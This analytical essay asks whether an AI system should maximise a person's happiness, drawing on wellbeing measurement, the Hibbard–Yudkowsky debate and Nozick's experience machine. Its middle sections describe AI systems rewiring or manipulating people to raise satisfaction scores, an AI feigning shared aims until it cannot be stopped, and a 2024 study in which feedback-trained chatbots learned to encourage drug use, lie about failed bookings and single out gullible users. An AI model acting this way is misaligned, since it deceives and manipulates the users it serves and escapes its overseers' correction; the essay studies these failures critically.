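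A floor requires less of the function than maximisation does. The function has to identify terrible outcomes, on which annotators mostly agree, but it doesn't matter whether it ranks $101,101 above $100,000. A floor does need a sensible threshold, τ, and since a score of zero has no special meaning, the designers would have to set τ by comparison with familiar cases, such as just above the score for a broken wrist. Even then, given RoBERTa-large's scores, a floor that ruled out the car accident could have allowed the death of everyone on Earth. Maximisation is even more vulnerable to the function's errors, because a system that searches for high scores will also find outcomes the function mistakenly scores highly.

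### Getting used to a bad life

Any function trained on human judgements also inherits their faults. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen objected to happiness as a measure of wellbeing because people adapt to deprivation. Someone who has been poor or dominated all her life may learn to want little and to enjoy what she gets, and a survey then records her as doing fairly well. In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985) he described a 1944 health survey near Calcutta, just after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, and hardly any of the widows did, although widows were generally the more deprived group.

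How adaptation affects a measure of happiness depends on whether people's feelings have changed or only their standards. A woman who reports a 7 after years of hardship may feel better than she did at first, in which case a hedonist would say that the number is right and that Sen's complaint is about hedonism. Or she may feel as bad as ever but have lowered her standard for a 7, in which case everyone would agree that the number is wrong. Satisfaction questions are more prone to this second problem because they ask people to judge their lives against some standard. A question about how much of yesterday she felt sad is less prone to it, but can still be affected.

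Defenders of surveys can reply that adaptation is often incomplete. Lucas, Clark and colleagues (2004), in *Unemployment Alters the Set Point for Life Satisfaction*, followed more than 24,000 people in Germany over 15 years. Those who lost their jobs became much less satisfied and then partly recovered, but on average they didn't return to their old level even after finding work again. So surveys can detect some lasting harms, but this doesn't help much with harms that began before the first survey. If Ana had worked under a bad manager for her whole career, her scores would show no drop for the system to detect.

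### Mistakes about one's own feelings

In *The Pursuit of Unhappiness* (2008), the philosopher Daniel Haybron argued that people are often mistaken about how they feel, even at the present moment. This is especially true of diffuse states such as mild anxiety, which they can easily stop noticing. Many people only discover how much a ventilation fan was bothering them when it stops. If someone had asked them a minute earlier, they would sincerely have said that they felt fine.

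The way a survey is run also affects the answers. The OECD reports that people give higher scores by phone than in person, and that most studies find lower scores online. It advises against asking about wellbeing straight after questions on income or politics, because those questions might influence the answers.

Still, the answers predict what people do, so they can't be mere noise. People dissatisfied with their jobs are more likely to leave them, and people dissatisfied with their marriages are more likely to divorce. Random errors also largely cancel out in a big enough sample. For this reason the OECD says its questions about yesterday's feelings are unsuitable for surveys of fewer than 2,000 people.

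That reply is good enough for a government comparing regions, but Ana's system measures only one person. Asking her every day for a year would average out unusual days, but it wouldn't correct for anxiety she regularly overlooks. Measuring her sleep, her voice or the tone of her messages might reveal something she has missed. But the designers would have to decide which of these signals indicate happiness, and the obvious way to check is to ask people how they feel.

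### Whether the steps are equal

Using averages or WELLBYs means assuming that each step on the 0–10 scale is the same size, so that going from 3 to 4 is as big an improvement as going from 7 to 8, but nobody knows whether this is true. For example, suppose the company behind Ana's system tries two ways of arranging people's weeks, a steady plan and a bold one. Everyone reports 6 under the steady plan, while under the bold plan half report 3 and half report 8, for an average of 5.5.

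The steady plan leaves everyone at 6, while the bold plan leaves half its people at 3 and half at 8. If all the steps on the scale are equal, the steady plan produces more satisfaction. If the two steps from 6 to 8 are together bigger than the three steps from 3 to 6, the bold plan produces more, and the survey answers alone can't rule that out. The ranking couldn't reverse like this if one plan had at least as many people as the other above every point on the scale, but the steady plan has more people above 3, 4 and 5, and the bold plan has more above 6 and 7.

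The economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang generalised this worry in 2019, showing that one can reverse virtually any finding of this kind by stretching the scale while keeping the answers in order. *Identifying causal effects with subjective ordinal outcomes* (2022) explains that researchers can avoid this problem only by treating the numbers as real quantities or by making assumptions about how happiness is distributed. Bond and Lang also made the generous assumption that everyone uses the scale in the same way.

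Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, reply that many of these stretchings of the scale are far-fetched, and they measure how far people depart from equal steps. Their index is 0 if all the steps are equal and 1 if a single step takes up the whole scale. They asked 1,127 people in Britain and the United States to answer the life satisfaction question and then use sliders to show how far apart they had taken the numbers to be. The sliders started in random positions so that people who did nothing would not appear to have chosen equal steps. Among those who passed the researchers' checks, the average index was 0.17 after corrections. Three other methods gave similar results, including one that compared people's ratings of their own height with their actual height.

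They also re-analysed 73 published economics papers on wellbeing, which contained more than 28,000 estimates. About 60 per cent of the estimates could change sign if any stretching is allowed, and about 25 per cent could if only plausible stretching is allowed. Precise estimates and those from natural experiments were less likely to change sign.

This is a good answer to the claim that happiness data mean nothing, but it is less reassuring for anyone building an optimiser. By Kaiser and Lepinteur's formula, the steady plan loses its lead at an index of only about 0.05, with the steps from 3 to 6 slightly smaller than average and the steps from 6 to 8 slightly larger. That is well within the range they found in how people use the scale. They also found that estimates of trade-offs, which an optimiser constantly has to make, are less robust than the signs of effects. We can be fairly confident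 that unemployment lowers satisfaction and that income raises it, but estimates of how much income would make up for losing a job vary a great deal under plausible stretching of the scale.

Comparing medians would avoid the problem, since stretching the scale doesn't change who is in the middle. But the OECD recommends means, because with only eleven possible answers the median often stays the same when people's answers change. A median would also be a strange thing to maximise, since the system could ignore everyone well below it.

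### Using choices instead

Given these problems with self-reports, a designer might prefer to infer what is good for people from their choices, as economists long did. That would amount to measuring happiness if people chose whatever they expected to make them happiest. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, tested whether they do. They described pairs of options and asked people which they would choose and which would give them greater wellbeing. In one scenario, a job pays $80,000 and allows about 7.5 hours of sleep, while an otherwise similar job pays $140,000 but has unusual hours and allows less sleep.

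Benjamin and colleagues found that people usually said they would choose the option they expected to make them happier, but there were systematic exceptions. People's expectations about other things helped to explain their choices, including their sense of purpose, their control over their lives, their family's happiness and their social status.

The forecasting errors discussed earlier can't explain why the answers differ in these exceptions, because someone who overestimates how much she will enjoy the money will make the same mistake in both answers. She might be making some other mistake, such as taking the higher salary out of habit. Or she might want things besides happiness, a possibility that UCLA Anderson Review's *The Unhappy Quest for a Happiness Index* raises in discussing this research. The choices were also hypothetical, and people might choose differently if offered a real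 contract.

The designer still has to decide what the system should do when the two answers conflict. If it maximises predicted happiness, it will turn down the $140,000 job on behalf of people who would have taken it knowing that they would be less happy. If it follows their choices, it will accept the job but will no longer be maximising happiness.

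## Why a happiness target can be met by altering people

A happiness score depends partly on a person's circumstances and partly on the person. If Ana reports a 6, her AI system could raise the number by finding her a better job or by changing how she feels about the job she has. The instruction "maximise Ana's satisfaction" doesn't favour one over the other. Researchers took about a decade to state the problem this clearly, and they did so through a dispute over a plan to make powerful machines safe.

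### Smiling faces

The plan comes from *Super-intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2001), a column for a computer graphics magazine. Bill Hibbard, of the University of Wisconsin, expected machines to become far more intelligent than people. He didn't trust fixed rules to control them, because rules are ambiguous and a clever machine might look for loopholes. Instead, he wanted to motivate the machines with what he called unconditional love for all humans.

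Engineers would first train simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then build this ability permanently into more intelligent machines as their source of reinforcement, so that a machine would repeat behaviour that made people happy and drop behaviour that made them unhappy. The machine would also learn to predict future happiness and aim for it.

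Hibbard imagined such a machine knowing everyone intimately and introducing each person to an ideal partner, much as Ana's system introduced her to two friends. He also warned that a machine that maximised average happiness might learn to cause the deaths of unhappy people, since that raises the average. He therefore advised against using a single number, and suggested as a model the love of a mother who values each of her children.

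Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at what was then the Singularity Institute, described a different danger in a draft chapter he circulated in 2006. He asked whether a network trained to recognise smiling people would also respond to a tiny picture of a smiley face. If so, a superintelligent machine might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, called this contradictory because the machine was supposed to be intelligent enough to control the galaxy, yet unable to tell a smiley face from a human being.

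In an argument on a mailing list that June, Yudkowsky (2006) replied that the machine would run its code without looking in it for the programmers' intention. While the machine was weak, it couldn't make smiley faces by the trillion, so nobody would have a reason to teach it that such faces didn't count. By the time it could make them, the programmers' frowns would be a tiny part of its reinforcement.

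In a later essay, *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky distinguished telling two things apart from putting them in different categories. Any computer can detect that two pictures differ. But suppose the training examples are three smiles marked "positive" and some frowns, cats, boats and cars marked "negative". The rules "a person smiling" and "anything shaped like a smile" both fit all the examples, but only the second counts the smiley faces as positive. Yudkowsky illustrated this with a story, which he couldn't trace to a source, about an army neural network for spotting camouflaged tanks. The photographs with tanks had been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, and the network had learned to recognise the weather.

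Hibbard (2006) accepted that the relevant ability was sorting things as people do. But he said that people mostly agree about how to sort things. There is hardly any disagreement, for example, about whether a molecular smiley face is human. A machine reinforced for matching this consensus, he said, would learn it.

Hibbard has turned out to be largely right about this. Current language models can easily explain why a drawing of a smile isn't a happy person. A trained classifier can still make odd mistakes, and an optimiser may find them, but the smiley-face example no longer seems the best reason to worry about his plan.

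### The error Hibbard admitted

Recognising happiness correctly would not have stopped the machine from altering people. In the same essay, Yudkowsky argued that even if it had learned exactly what Hibbard meant by a smile, it could still wire people's faces into permanent smiles.

Another member of the mailing list, Robin Lee Powell, raised a version of the problem that didn't involve faces. The machine could find people's pleasure centres and leave them switched on. Hibbard (2006) answered that the machine should aim at long-term life satisfaction. He said that we don't regard someone in permanent ecstasy as satisfied with life in this sense, and that we look for activity, love, meaningful work and good conversation. He asked why a machine that understood people as well as Powell did would do something that Powell could see they wouldn't want. Powell replied that the machine would pursue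 only what makes people happy, whereas he cared about what they say they want.

By this time Hibbard had changed his design. In a passage from 2004 that Hibbard (2006) quoted to Yudkowsky, the machine keeps learning what happiness is, reinforced by people's agreement, instead of having a fixed ability to recognise it. It separately learns how to produce whatever it currently recognises as happiness. Hibbard wanted the machine to keep up with people as they changed.

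But this also makes the plan easier to subvert. If the machine changes people so that they find sitting quietly a satisfying life, and then asks them whether it has understood happiness well, they will say it has.

In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) admitted that his old idea was mistaken because a machine reinforced by long-term life satisfaction would modify humans to make them easier to satisfy. He described this as an instance of a general problem with reinforcement learning that Marcus Hutter and Daniel Dewey had already identified, and said that a newer paper replaced that idea. He still thought Yudkowsky's claim about smiley faces was wrong, but considered it moot.

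I think this admission damages the plan more than the smiley faces did, because the problem remains even if, as Hibbard had argued, the machine correctly identifies satisfaction, measures it accurately, and actually produces it.

### Three different failures

Two later examples made the worry widely known. In 2012 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in the *New Yorker* that a computer programmed to maximise pleasure might put us all on a dopamine drip. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) imagined an AI whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by answering his questions well, being charming and making money. Once it is intelligent enough, it puts electrodes in the pleasure centres of his brain.

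Bostrom used the term "perverse instantiation" for achieving a goal as stated, but in a way that the people who set it neither foresaw nor wanted. The IEET, an institute concerned with emerging technologies, published a commentary on several of his examples. In one, an AI told to make people smile paralyses their facial muscles. If its programmers forbid it to interfere with the muscles, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them.

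Writers often treat all these examples as one problem, but they involve three different failures.

A machine that paralyses faces into smiles or manufactures smileys is maximising a sign of happiness without making anyone feel better. Measuring feelings instead of expressions would solve this, because a frozen smile would no longer count towards the target.

Better measurement wouldn't prevent the outcome in Bostrom's example. If the electrodes work, the sponsor really does feel enormous pleasure, and a perfect pleasure detector would give the result the highest score. This is wireheading, and for an optimiser with the right technology it is a good solution. The problem is that the sponsor didn't want pleasure by this route, though a hedonist might say that he is better off all the same. Aiming at satisfaction instead of pleasure, as Hibbard proposed, would help here as long as people go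 on disapproving of a life with electrodes.

The failure Hibbard admitted is that the machine can change whether people disapprove. *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore, 2014) quotes Luke Muehlhauser's example of a machine that rewires people to be happiest sitting quietly in jars. They needn't be ecstatic. If asked how satisfied they are with their lives, they sincerely answer 10, because the machine has changed the standard by which they judge. Neither a better detector nor a better survey question would reveal a problem, since both rely on the altered person.

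A system could alter people without brain surgery, by changing what they see. Suppose Ana's system stops showing her posts from friends who earn more than she does. After a few months, her idea of a decent salary has fallen and her satisfaction has risen from 6 to 7, though her salary is the same. Sen worried that people in hardship learn to expect little. A system could teach Ana to do the same because it raises her score.

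Changing people isn't always bad. Someone who sees a therapist about her perfectionism wants to become easier to satisfy, and someone who takes antidepressants wants her mood to change. We can't tell these people from the ones in the jars by their satisfaction scores, but the obvious difference is that these people asked for the change.

### Approval as a reward and as a condition

To see why an optimiser might prefer altering people, suppose the company behind Ana's system has £60,000 to spend on its users, all of whom report a satisfaction of 6. It can improve a user's circumstances by arranging shorter hours and a better manager, which costs £6,000 and raises satisfaction to 7.5 for a year. Or it can give the user an implant that brightens their mood, which costs £300 and raises satisfaction to 9.

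A system that maximises WELLBYs will spend its whole budget on implants, because that helps two hundred people by 3 points each, for a total of 600 WELLBYs. Spending the same budget on improving people's circumstances would help ten people by 1.5 points each, for a total of 15.

I made up these numbers, and no such implant is on sale. But there is reason to expect a difference in this direction if the technology ever becomes good. Decent managers are scarce, every workplace is different, and changing one requires other people to cooperate, while a method that acts directly on the brain would work in much the same way for everyone.

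The designers might try to fix this by rewarding approval as well. Suppose the system gets 2 extra points whenever a user approves of what it did. Ignoring costs, it has three options for Ana:

| | Satisfaction | Approves beforehand? | Approves afterwards? | Score with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter hours and a better manager | 7.5 | Yes | Yes | 9.5 |
| Implant | 9 | No | No | 9 |
| Implant that also makes her glad to have it | 9 | No | Yes | 11 |

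The bonus puts the better job ahead of the ordinary implant. But the implant that changes her mind also earns the bonus, so it beats the better job by 1.5 points however large the bonus is. Increasing the bonus only increases the reward for changing her mind.

Yudkowsky made essentially this objection to Hibbard's 2004 design. He thought that even if rewarding agreement worked, the machine would mass-produce whatever it classified as programmers saying "Yes, that's happiness!"

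Now suppose that approval is a condition rather than a source of points. The system may do only what Ana has already agreed to, and among those options it picks the one with the highest satisfaction. She has refused both implants, so it arranges the shorter hours. Her score is 7.5, whereas it would have been 9 if the system had ignored her refusal.

In symbols, where S(a) is her satisfaction after action a, the two designs are:

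- approval as a reward: maximise S(a) + b × (approval after a)
- approval as a condition: maximise S(a) among actions she approved before a

The difference in timing is essential because the first design lets the system influence the approval it is rewarded for. In the second, the implant can still change a person's mind, but too late to affect the reward.

A condition requiring Ana's consent can still fail in at least two ways. If it doesn't cover everything the system does to influence her answer, the system could spend six months making her like the idea of an implant and then ask her. And if the system writes the question, it can describe the implant as "a small device that supports your mood". The condition therefore shifts the incentive to influence Ana to the period before she answers, and the designers have to protect her judgement during that time. It is harder to say what to do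 when someone's answer changes for other reasons, and that question belongs to the theory of consent.

### Whether a competent system would ask first

Richard Loosemore, then at Wells College, thought these disaster stories were incoherent because they require a machine that is intelligent enough to be unstoppable but also believes that benevolence could mean violently forcing something on people. He pointed out that we would call a person who proposed rewiring everyone's brain insane, and asked why we would call a machine that proposed it superintelligent.

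Loosemore's remedy was a piece of "checking code" that compares the machine's plans with what the programmers say they intended. He was replying to a 2011 paper in which Yudkowsky questioned a similar safeguard, because a machine that prefers to maximise its programmers' satisfaction with its code might do best by rewiring the programmers. Loosemore found it odd that a machine that is supposed to check with people before acting would rewire their brains before asking them.

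In *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a longer version of the paper, Loosemore suspected that Yudkowsky had assumed, without saying so, that efficiency overrides everything else. A designer could avoid the problem by making efficiency a low priority.

I think the issue is how each machine treats its programmers' approval, rather than efficiency. Yudkowsky's machine treats their satisfaction as something to maximise, and rewiring them maximises it, so it is like the system that scores 11 in the table. Loosemore's machine treats asking as a condition, so it would have to ask about the rewiring first, and the programmers would refuse. Each of them is right about his own machine. Loosemore shows that the disaster isn't inevitable, but a designer who merely adds human approval to the goal hasn't avoided it, as Yudkowsky shows.

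Loosemore also argued more generally that an intelligent machine would know its reasoning is fallible, so when its programmers protest that the dopamine drip is a terrible mistake, it ought to consider that they may be right. He thought a machine that knows it can be wrong but replies "I don't care" is contradicting itself.

The sponsor's protest that he never meant *this* is evidence of what he intended, but the goal of Bostrom's AI is to make him happy, not to fulfil his intentions. The AI may be unsure whether the electrodes will work, how long they will last or whether they will cause an infection. It should listen carefully to a surgeon who raises any of these points, but the sponsor's protest has no bearing on them.

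In a passage the IEET commentary quotes, Bostrom says that such an AI may well understand what its programmers meant, but would care about it "only instrumentally". It might use this knowledge to pretend to share their aims until they could no longer stop it. Similarly, a salesman on commission can understand that his customer would be better off with the cheaper phone and use that understanding to sell the expensive one.

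Loosemore predicted that even a badly designed machine would notice its incoherence and redesign itself to be safe. This is the weakest part of his case, because a machine whose only goal is pleasure has no reason to become one that asks permission if it predicts that the new version will produce less pleasure.

His argument is stronger when he questions whether anyone will build a machine with a single explicit goal. He preferred systems in which many weak constraints jointly determine behaviour, as he thought they do in humans. Today's language models are arguably closer to that than to the machines Yudkowsky described. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* makes the related point that developers need only a system that follows instructions safely, not one that optimises the long-term future very hard, and that this leaves much more room for error.

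This would greatly reduce the danger of wireheading. It would not help with a system like Ana's, though, which has the kind of long-term goal the essay recommends avoiding. A commenter on Loosemore's essay added that the famous scenarios are only illustrations. Designers can block any particular one, but they can't expect to anticipate all the others.

### Chatbots trained to please

Existing language models can be used to test whether a system that can give good advice will keep giving it when something else earns more reward. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small language models to earn the equivalent of a thumbs-up from users, who were played by other language models. Their main model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, had already had safety training and behaved well in almost all of the tests beforehand.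 In each round, the researchers collected conversations and trained the model to respond more as it had in those that users especially liked, and less as it had in those they especially disliked.

The researchers set up four kinds of conversation. In one, users wanted encouragement for something harmful, such as taking drugs, and liked responses that gave it. In another, users asked whether to try something harmful for the first time, and gave better feedback later if they had gone ahead and enjoyed it. In a third, users asked political questions that revealed their own opinions. In the last, users asked the model to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool failed and they couldn't see the error.

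Within a few rounds of training, the model was encouraging drug use, leaving out the risks of harmful choices, agreeing with extreme political opinions and claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The researchers found similar problems when they trained Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

Most of this comes from mistaking a thumbs-up for wellbeing, when it is only a sign that someone is better off. But sometimes, when a booking failed, the model asked whether the user really wanted to go to New York in this weather. A user who gives up on the trip no longer needs a ticket. This is a very small version of Hibbard's error, because the model gets its reward by changing what the user wants.

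The researchers then made the drug-use conversations more realistic. Only 2 per cent of users rewarded harmful encouragement, and the descriptions of these users suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage them and kept giving everyone else appropriate advice. In a further check, the effect didn't depend on describing those users as gullible.

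This result bears directly on Loosemore's argument. The model could still give good advice, and did so to the other 98 per cent, but it gave bad advice where training rewarded that more. Loosemore could fairly reply that an 8-billion-parameter model is far less competent than the system he had in mind. But if competence protects people, it must do so by changing what training rewards, and the ability to give good advice didn't change those rewards here.

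The obvious remedies worked poorly. Adding ordinary safety data, even up to 75 per cent of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful encouragement, though it improved the model's scores on standard safety tests. Using another language model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data worked better in some cases. In the booking conversations, filtering stopped the model from lying, but the model learned to steer users away from booking instead, which is harder to detect.

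Williams and colleagues also let one of the trained models write out its reasoning before it answered. When it was about to encourage something harmful, it almost always justified this by appealing to the user's wellbeing, and it was often willing to deceive users for what it presented as their own good. The researchers call this motivated reasoning, since the training had rewarded only the answers and the justifications appeared anyway. They warn that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer. So if a system like Ana's said it had kept something from her for her own happiness, that would be poor evidence of its real reason.

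All the users in these experiments were simulated, and the researchers concede that some of the feedback was unrealistic. They also tried rewarding the model over longer conversations, of up to ten steps, which one might expect to produce more manipulation, but the training was unstable and the harm didn't increase much. The experiments show what this kind of training can produce when some users reward harmful answers, but not how often such training leads to harm with real people.

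More recently, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) and Akbulut and colleagues (2026) ran trials with real people and found them willing to take a chatbot's advice on personal matters. Neither team trained its chatbot to raise a score, so the results don't show that a system would learn to exploit this influence. They do suggest that a system rewarded for Ana's satisfaction could change her a good deal just by talking to her.

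## Whether anything but experience makes a life go well

If the electrodes in Bostrom's example give the sponsor more pleasure than anything else could, a hedonist has to say that they are good for him. Most philosophers disagree, usually by appealing to a thought experiment about a more sophisticated device. In *The Experience Machine*, Nozick (1974) imagines neuropsychologists who could stimulate your brain so that you seemed to be writing a great novel or making a friend while you floated in a tank. You would choose two years of experiences from a large library, believe they were real while they lasted, and then come out briefly to choose the next two years. Other people could plug in too, so nobody would need you outside. Nozick asks whether you would plug in for life.

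Nozick expected most readers to refuse the machine, and he gave three reasons. We want to write the novel ourselves, not just seem to write it. We also care what kind of people we are, and someone who has spent years in a tank is neither brave nor kind. Finally, the machine confines us to a world that people have made and gives us no contact with anything deeper.

He then imagined further machines to make up for what the original one lacks. A transformation machine would turn you into whatever sort of person you wanted to be. A result machine would produce in the real world any result you would have produced. He was most disturbed by these machines' "living of our lives for us".

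Ana's friends and work are real, so she isn't in an experience machine. Her AI system is more like the result machine, because it dropped the draining friend for her when she might eventually have done so herself.

### Three conclusions from one machine

People have drawn at least three conclusions from Nozick's story:

- People do not want only experiences.
- Wellbeing does not consist only of experiences.
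- Nobody may plug a person in against her will.

The conclusion about wants is psychological. It follows if people understand the offer and turn it down because they care about something besides how their lives will feel. The philosopher Fred Feldman thinks this is all Nozick was claiming in 1974.

The conclusion about wellbeing needs more. Bramble (2016), in *The Experience Machine*, reconstructs the argument like this:

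1. Plugging in would not be best for a person.
2. If hedonism is true, plugging in would be best for her.
3. So hedonism is false.

The same argument works against any experience-based view, because the machine can supply whatever experiences the view counts as good. Premise 1 is about what is good for the person, which may not be what she wants. Silverstein (2000), in *In Defense of Happiness*, accuses Nozick of confusing what is good for her with what she wants by using "matters" for both. Whether it rains tomorrow can matter to Ana, because she has hopes about it, without rain being part of her wellbeing.

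Silverstein also imagines a world where tobacco companies have made cigarettes so addictive that almost everyone wants to smoke for its own sake, though nobody enjoys it and it makes them unhappy. We can't conclude that something is good for people just because nearly all of them want it for its own sake.

Bramble replies that Nozick never inferred premise 1 from what people want. In a later version of the argument, from 1989, Nozick wrote that connection to reality is important "whether or not we desire it". According to Bramble, the question of whether you would plug in is meant only to get you to see that plugging in wouldn't be best for you. This reading answers Silverstein's charge of ambiguity, but it leaves premise 1 with no support except that most people find it obvious. If something other than its truth explains why they find it obvious, the argument is much weaker.

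The conclusion about force depends on a moral premise about what people may do to one another, which neither of the other conclusions provides. Someone who thinks reality matters a good deal could still believe that the machine would be best for a man in constant, untreatable pain, and also that it would be wrong to put him in it without asking. A critic of hedonism might think that a woman who has lived happily in a machine for years would be better off outside, but that doesn't entitle the critic to pull her out.

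### What people choose

For decades philosophers assumed that nearly everyone would refuse to plug into an experience machine. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) gave Nozick's 1974 scenario to 79 first-year students, and 66 (84 per cent) preferred reality. But according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, about a third of those who refused had ignored some part of the set-up, for instance by worrying that the machine might break down. Another 9 per cent said, roughly, that it would be depressing to come out every two years.

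Felipe De Brigard had already reversed the choice in his 2010 paper *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* He asked 72 American undergraduates to imagine learning that they had been in an experience machine all along. As quoted in *A Response to Experience Machine* (2022), the staff apologise because "you were not supposed to be connected; someone else was". The student can stay, with no memory of the conversation, or go back to real life.

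One group was told nothing about their real lives, and 54 per cent of them chose to leave the machine. Another group was told that they were really prisoners in a maximum security prison, and only 13 per cent chose to leave. A third group was told that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco, and 50 per cent chose to leave. De Brigard concluded that people refuse Nozick's machine largely because of status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are.

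The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers the 13 per cent figure as evidence for this bias, but it comes from the group for whom leaving the machine meant prison. People could prefer a pleasant illusion to prison without being biased or hedonists. The Monaco result is stronger evidence of the bias, because half of that group turned down a comfortable real life. But the group had only about 24 people, so the true share could easily be between 31 and 69 per cent. If status quo bias affects these answers, it makes people more likely to stay in the machine. More than half of the students who knew nothing about their real lives still chose to leave, so they may have cared a lot about reality.

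Staying in the machine may not be irrational either. The philosopher Basil Smith objected that leaving would mean losing everyone you know. He tested a version that stressed having to start life anew on a more varied sample from two countries, and 71 per cent chose to stay. *Experience machine experiments* describes later work designed partly to test whether people's attachment to their existing relationships explains De Brigard's result.

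*Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) again attributes refusals to enter Nozick's machine to biases such as risk aversion, and points out that people find meaning in virtual worlds such as Second Life. But people in Second Life know they are in a virtual world, and many of those they meet there are real, so they keep much of what Nozick's machine would take away.

Weijers tried to remove the bias in both directions. He asked students to advise a stranger called Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality. Nearly all of Boris's best experiences happened in the machine. He must now choose one permanently, and he won't remember choosing. The students had to say which choice would be best for Boris himself, ignoring effects on others and assuming that the machine works perfectly.

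Of the students who answered, 54.5 per cent recommended the machine. In an earlier round in 2011, 48 per cent had recommended it for a stranger with an ordinary past, and 60 per cent for one who had spent half his life in the machine and half in reality. That difference fell just short of statistical significance, so it is weak evidence that the divided past removes much bias. Weijers concluded that his scenario doesn't provide strong evidence for or against experience-based views.

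In 2018 Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven tested less alarming alternatives to Nozick's machine. In their study, 29 per cent of people accepted a short version of Nozick's offer, 53 per cent accepted a pill that would give them pleasant experiences, and 89 per cent accepted a pill that would improve their general functioning. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that someone who takes the experience pill still perceives the world as it is, but feels better about it than the facts warrant. So the 53 per cent result doesn't show that people are willing to give up reality for pleasure. It is more relevant to an AI system that improves people's moods directly, since about half of the participants seem not to have minded that.

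### Equal happiness

A simpler explanation for much of this is that people might think reality is good for them but pleasure is better, and so give up reality when the machine offers a lot more pleasure. Cosker-Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, points out that this would explain why so many of De Brigard's students preferred the machine to prison but far fewer preferred it to Monaco. It would also explain the advice to Boris, whose life in the machine was vastly more enjoyable.

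To test this, Cosker-Rowland rewrote Boris's story so that he would be equally happy either way, and gave it to 81 people recruited online. This time 73 of them, or 90 per cent, said the real life would be best for him. Of the eight who chose the machine, seven either seemed to have ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

The survey didn't offer the answer a hedonist should give, that the two lives are equally good. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that this mistake is serious enough to undermine the study. Cosker-Rowland had anticipated the objection, replying that indifferent people should have split about evenly between the two boxes, and that only one of the 73 wrote in the explanation that the choice didn't matter. This defence is reasonable, but it relies on people mentioning their indifference without being asked. The study should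 be run again with a third box for "equally good".

Löhr's *The experience machine and the expertise defense* (2018) tested whether philosophers judge experience machine cases better than laypeople do. Among those who chose reality, 46 per cent of the philosophers and 39 per cent of the laypeople had misimagined the scenario, and the philosophers were only slightly more consistent across versions. One philosopher explained that he couldn't ignore his dependents, although the scenario told him to. In 2021 Kelly Inglis asked people about a machine that would give everyone pure pleasure without any simulated world, and only 5.3 per cent thought this would be a good future. This result matters for any plan to maximise happiness worldwide, but it is less direct evidence about wellbeing, because a future can be bad without being bad for the people in it.

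### How hedonists explain the intuition away

Some hedonists say that people refuse to plug in because they fear, for example, that the power might fail or the operators might turn out to be sadists. Silverstein defends hedonism but rejects this reply, because anyone who can imagine the machine can also imagine it working reliably. Most people still say no when we leave out the decision and ask, as Bramble suggests, whether it was best for someone to have plugged in, given that nothing went wrong.

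The same argument weakens the appeal to status quo bias but may not defeat it, because a bias that makes people unwilling to enter the machine could also affect their judgement about whether entering is good for them.

Silverstein's own explanation is about where our desires come from. When something makes us happy, we come to want it more, and eventually we want it for itself. People who think only about their own happiness tend not to find it, as Sidgwick noted, so we learn from experience to care about friendship, study and much else. We also learn to care about reality, because deception usually ends in suffering, though inside the machine it never would. On this account, our horror of the machine is a useful habit carried over to a case it doesn't fit, much as someone who has learned to avoid snakes might recoil from a harmless one.

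Roger Crisp, another hedonist, gives an evolutionary explanation of why we value honesty and accomplishment. Early humans who valued honesty were harder to deceive. Those who thought accomplishment mattered in itself became better hunters, and their groups rewarded them with food and status. We may have inherited their attitudes whether or not honesty and accomplishment are good for us in themselves.

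These explanations are plausible, but Bramble raises three difficulties. It is unclear how wanting contact with reality for yourself would produce the feeling that it is good for people in general. He also doubts that he has such desires, yet he finds premise 1 highly intuitive. And theorists of wellbeing have to trust some intuitions, so the hedonist must say which ones. This last difficulty seems the most serious. Believing that pleasure is good and pain is bad obviously helps creatures survive and reproduce, so if an evolutionary origin discredits the belief that accomplishment is good, it is hard to see why it wouldn't also discredit the belief that pleasure is good.

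Silverstein goes further and argues that if all our desires grew out of happiness, the best explanation is that happiness is the only thing good for us in itself. But a child may start the piano for the praise and end up loving music, and this history doesn't show that praise is the only good thing about playing. Silverstein also concedes that happiness may be just a large part of what forms our desires. That weaker claim still casts some doubt on the intuition about the experience machine, but it can't support his further argument, which requires all our desires to come from happiness.

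He is more persuasive when he separates wellbeing from other kinds of value. A life in a tank may be unattractive, or unworthy of a human being, and still go well for the person living it. Nozick removed one source of confusion by letting everyone plug in, so that nobody would be abandoning others who needed help. The thought that such a life is undignified is harder to remove. When people are asked how well Boris's life goes for him, they may be partly saying whether they admire him.

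### Whether the machine could supply love

A hedonist can also accept premise 1 and deny premise 2. Bramble (2016), in *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*, suggests that the machine couldn't provide the full pleasures of love and friendship, which he thinks are among the greatest there are. If a friend has no real affection for you, he will be a little too impatient or too patient, or will miss the moment when you need comforting. You may not notice for years, but your time together will lack something. Simulated friends would have the same problem as long as they felt nothing.

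The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this contradicts the thought experiment, since Nozick specified that the machine gives you the experience of loving someone and being loved in return. That objection seems right about the thought experiment, but whether actual technology could give you that experience depends on whether software that loves nobody can behave well enough for long enough. Bramble's answer to that question may not remain true as the software improves.

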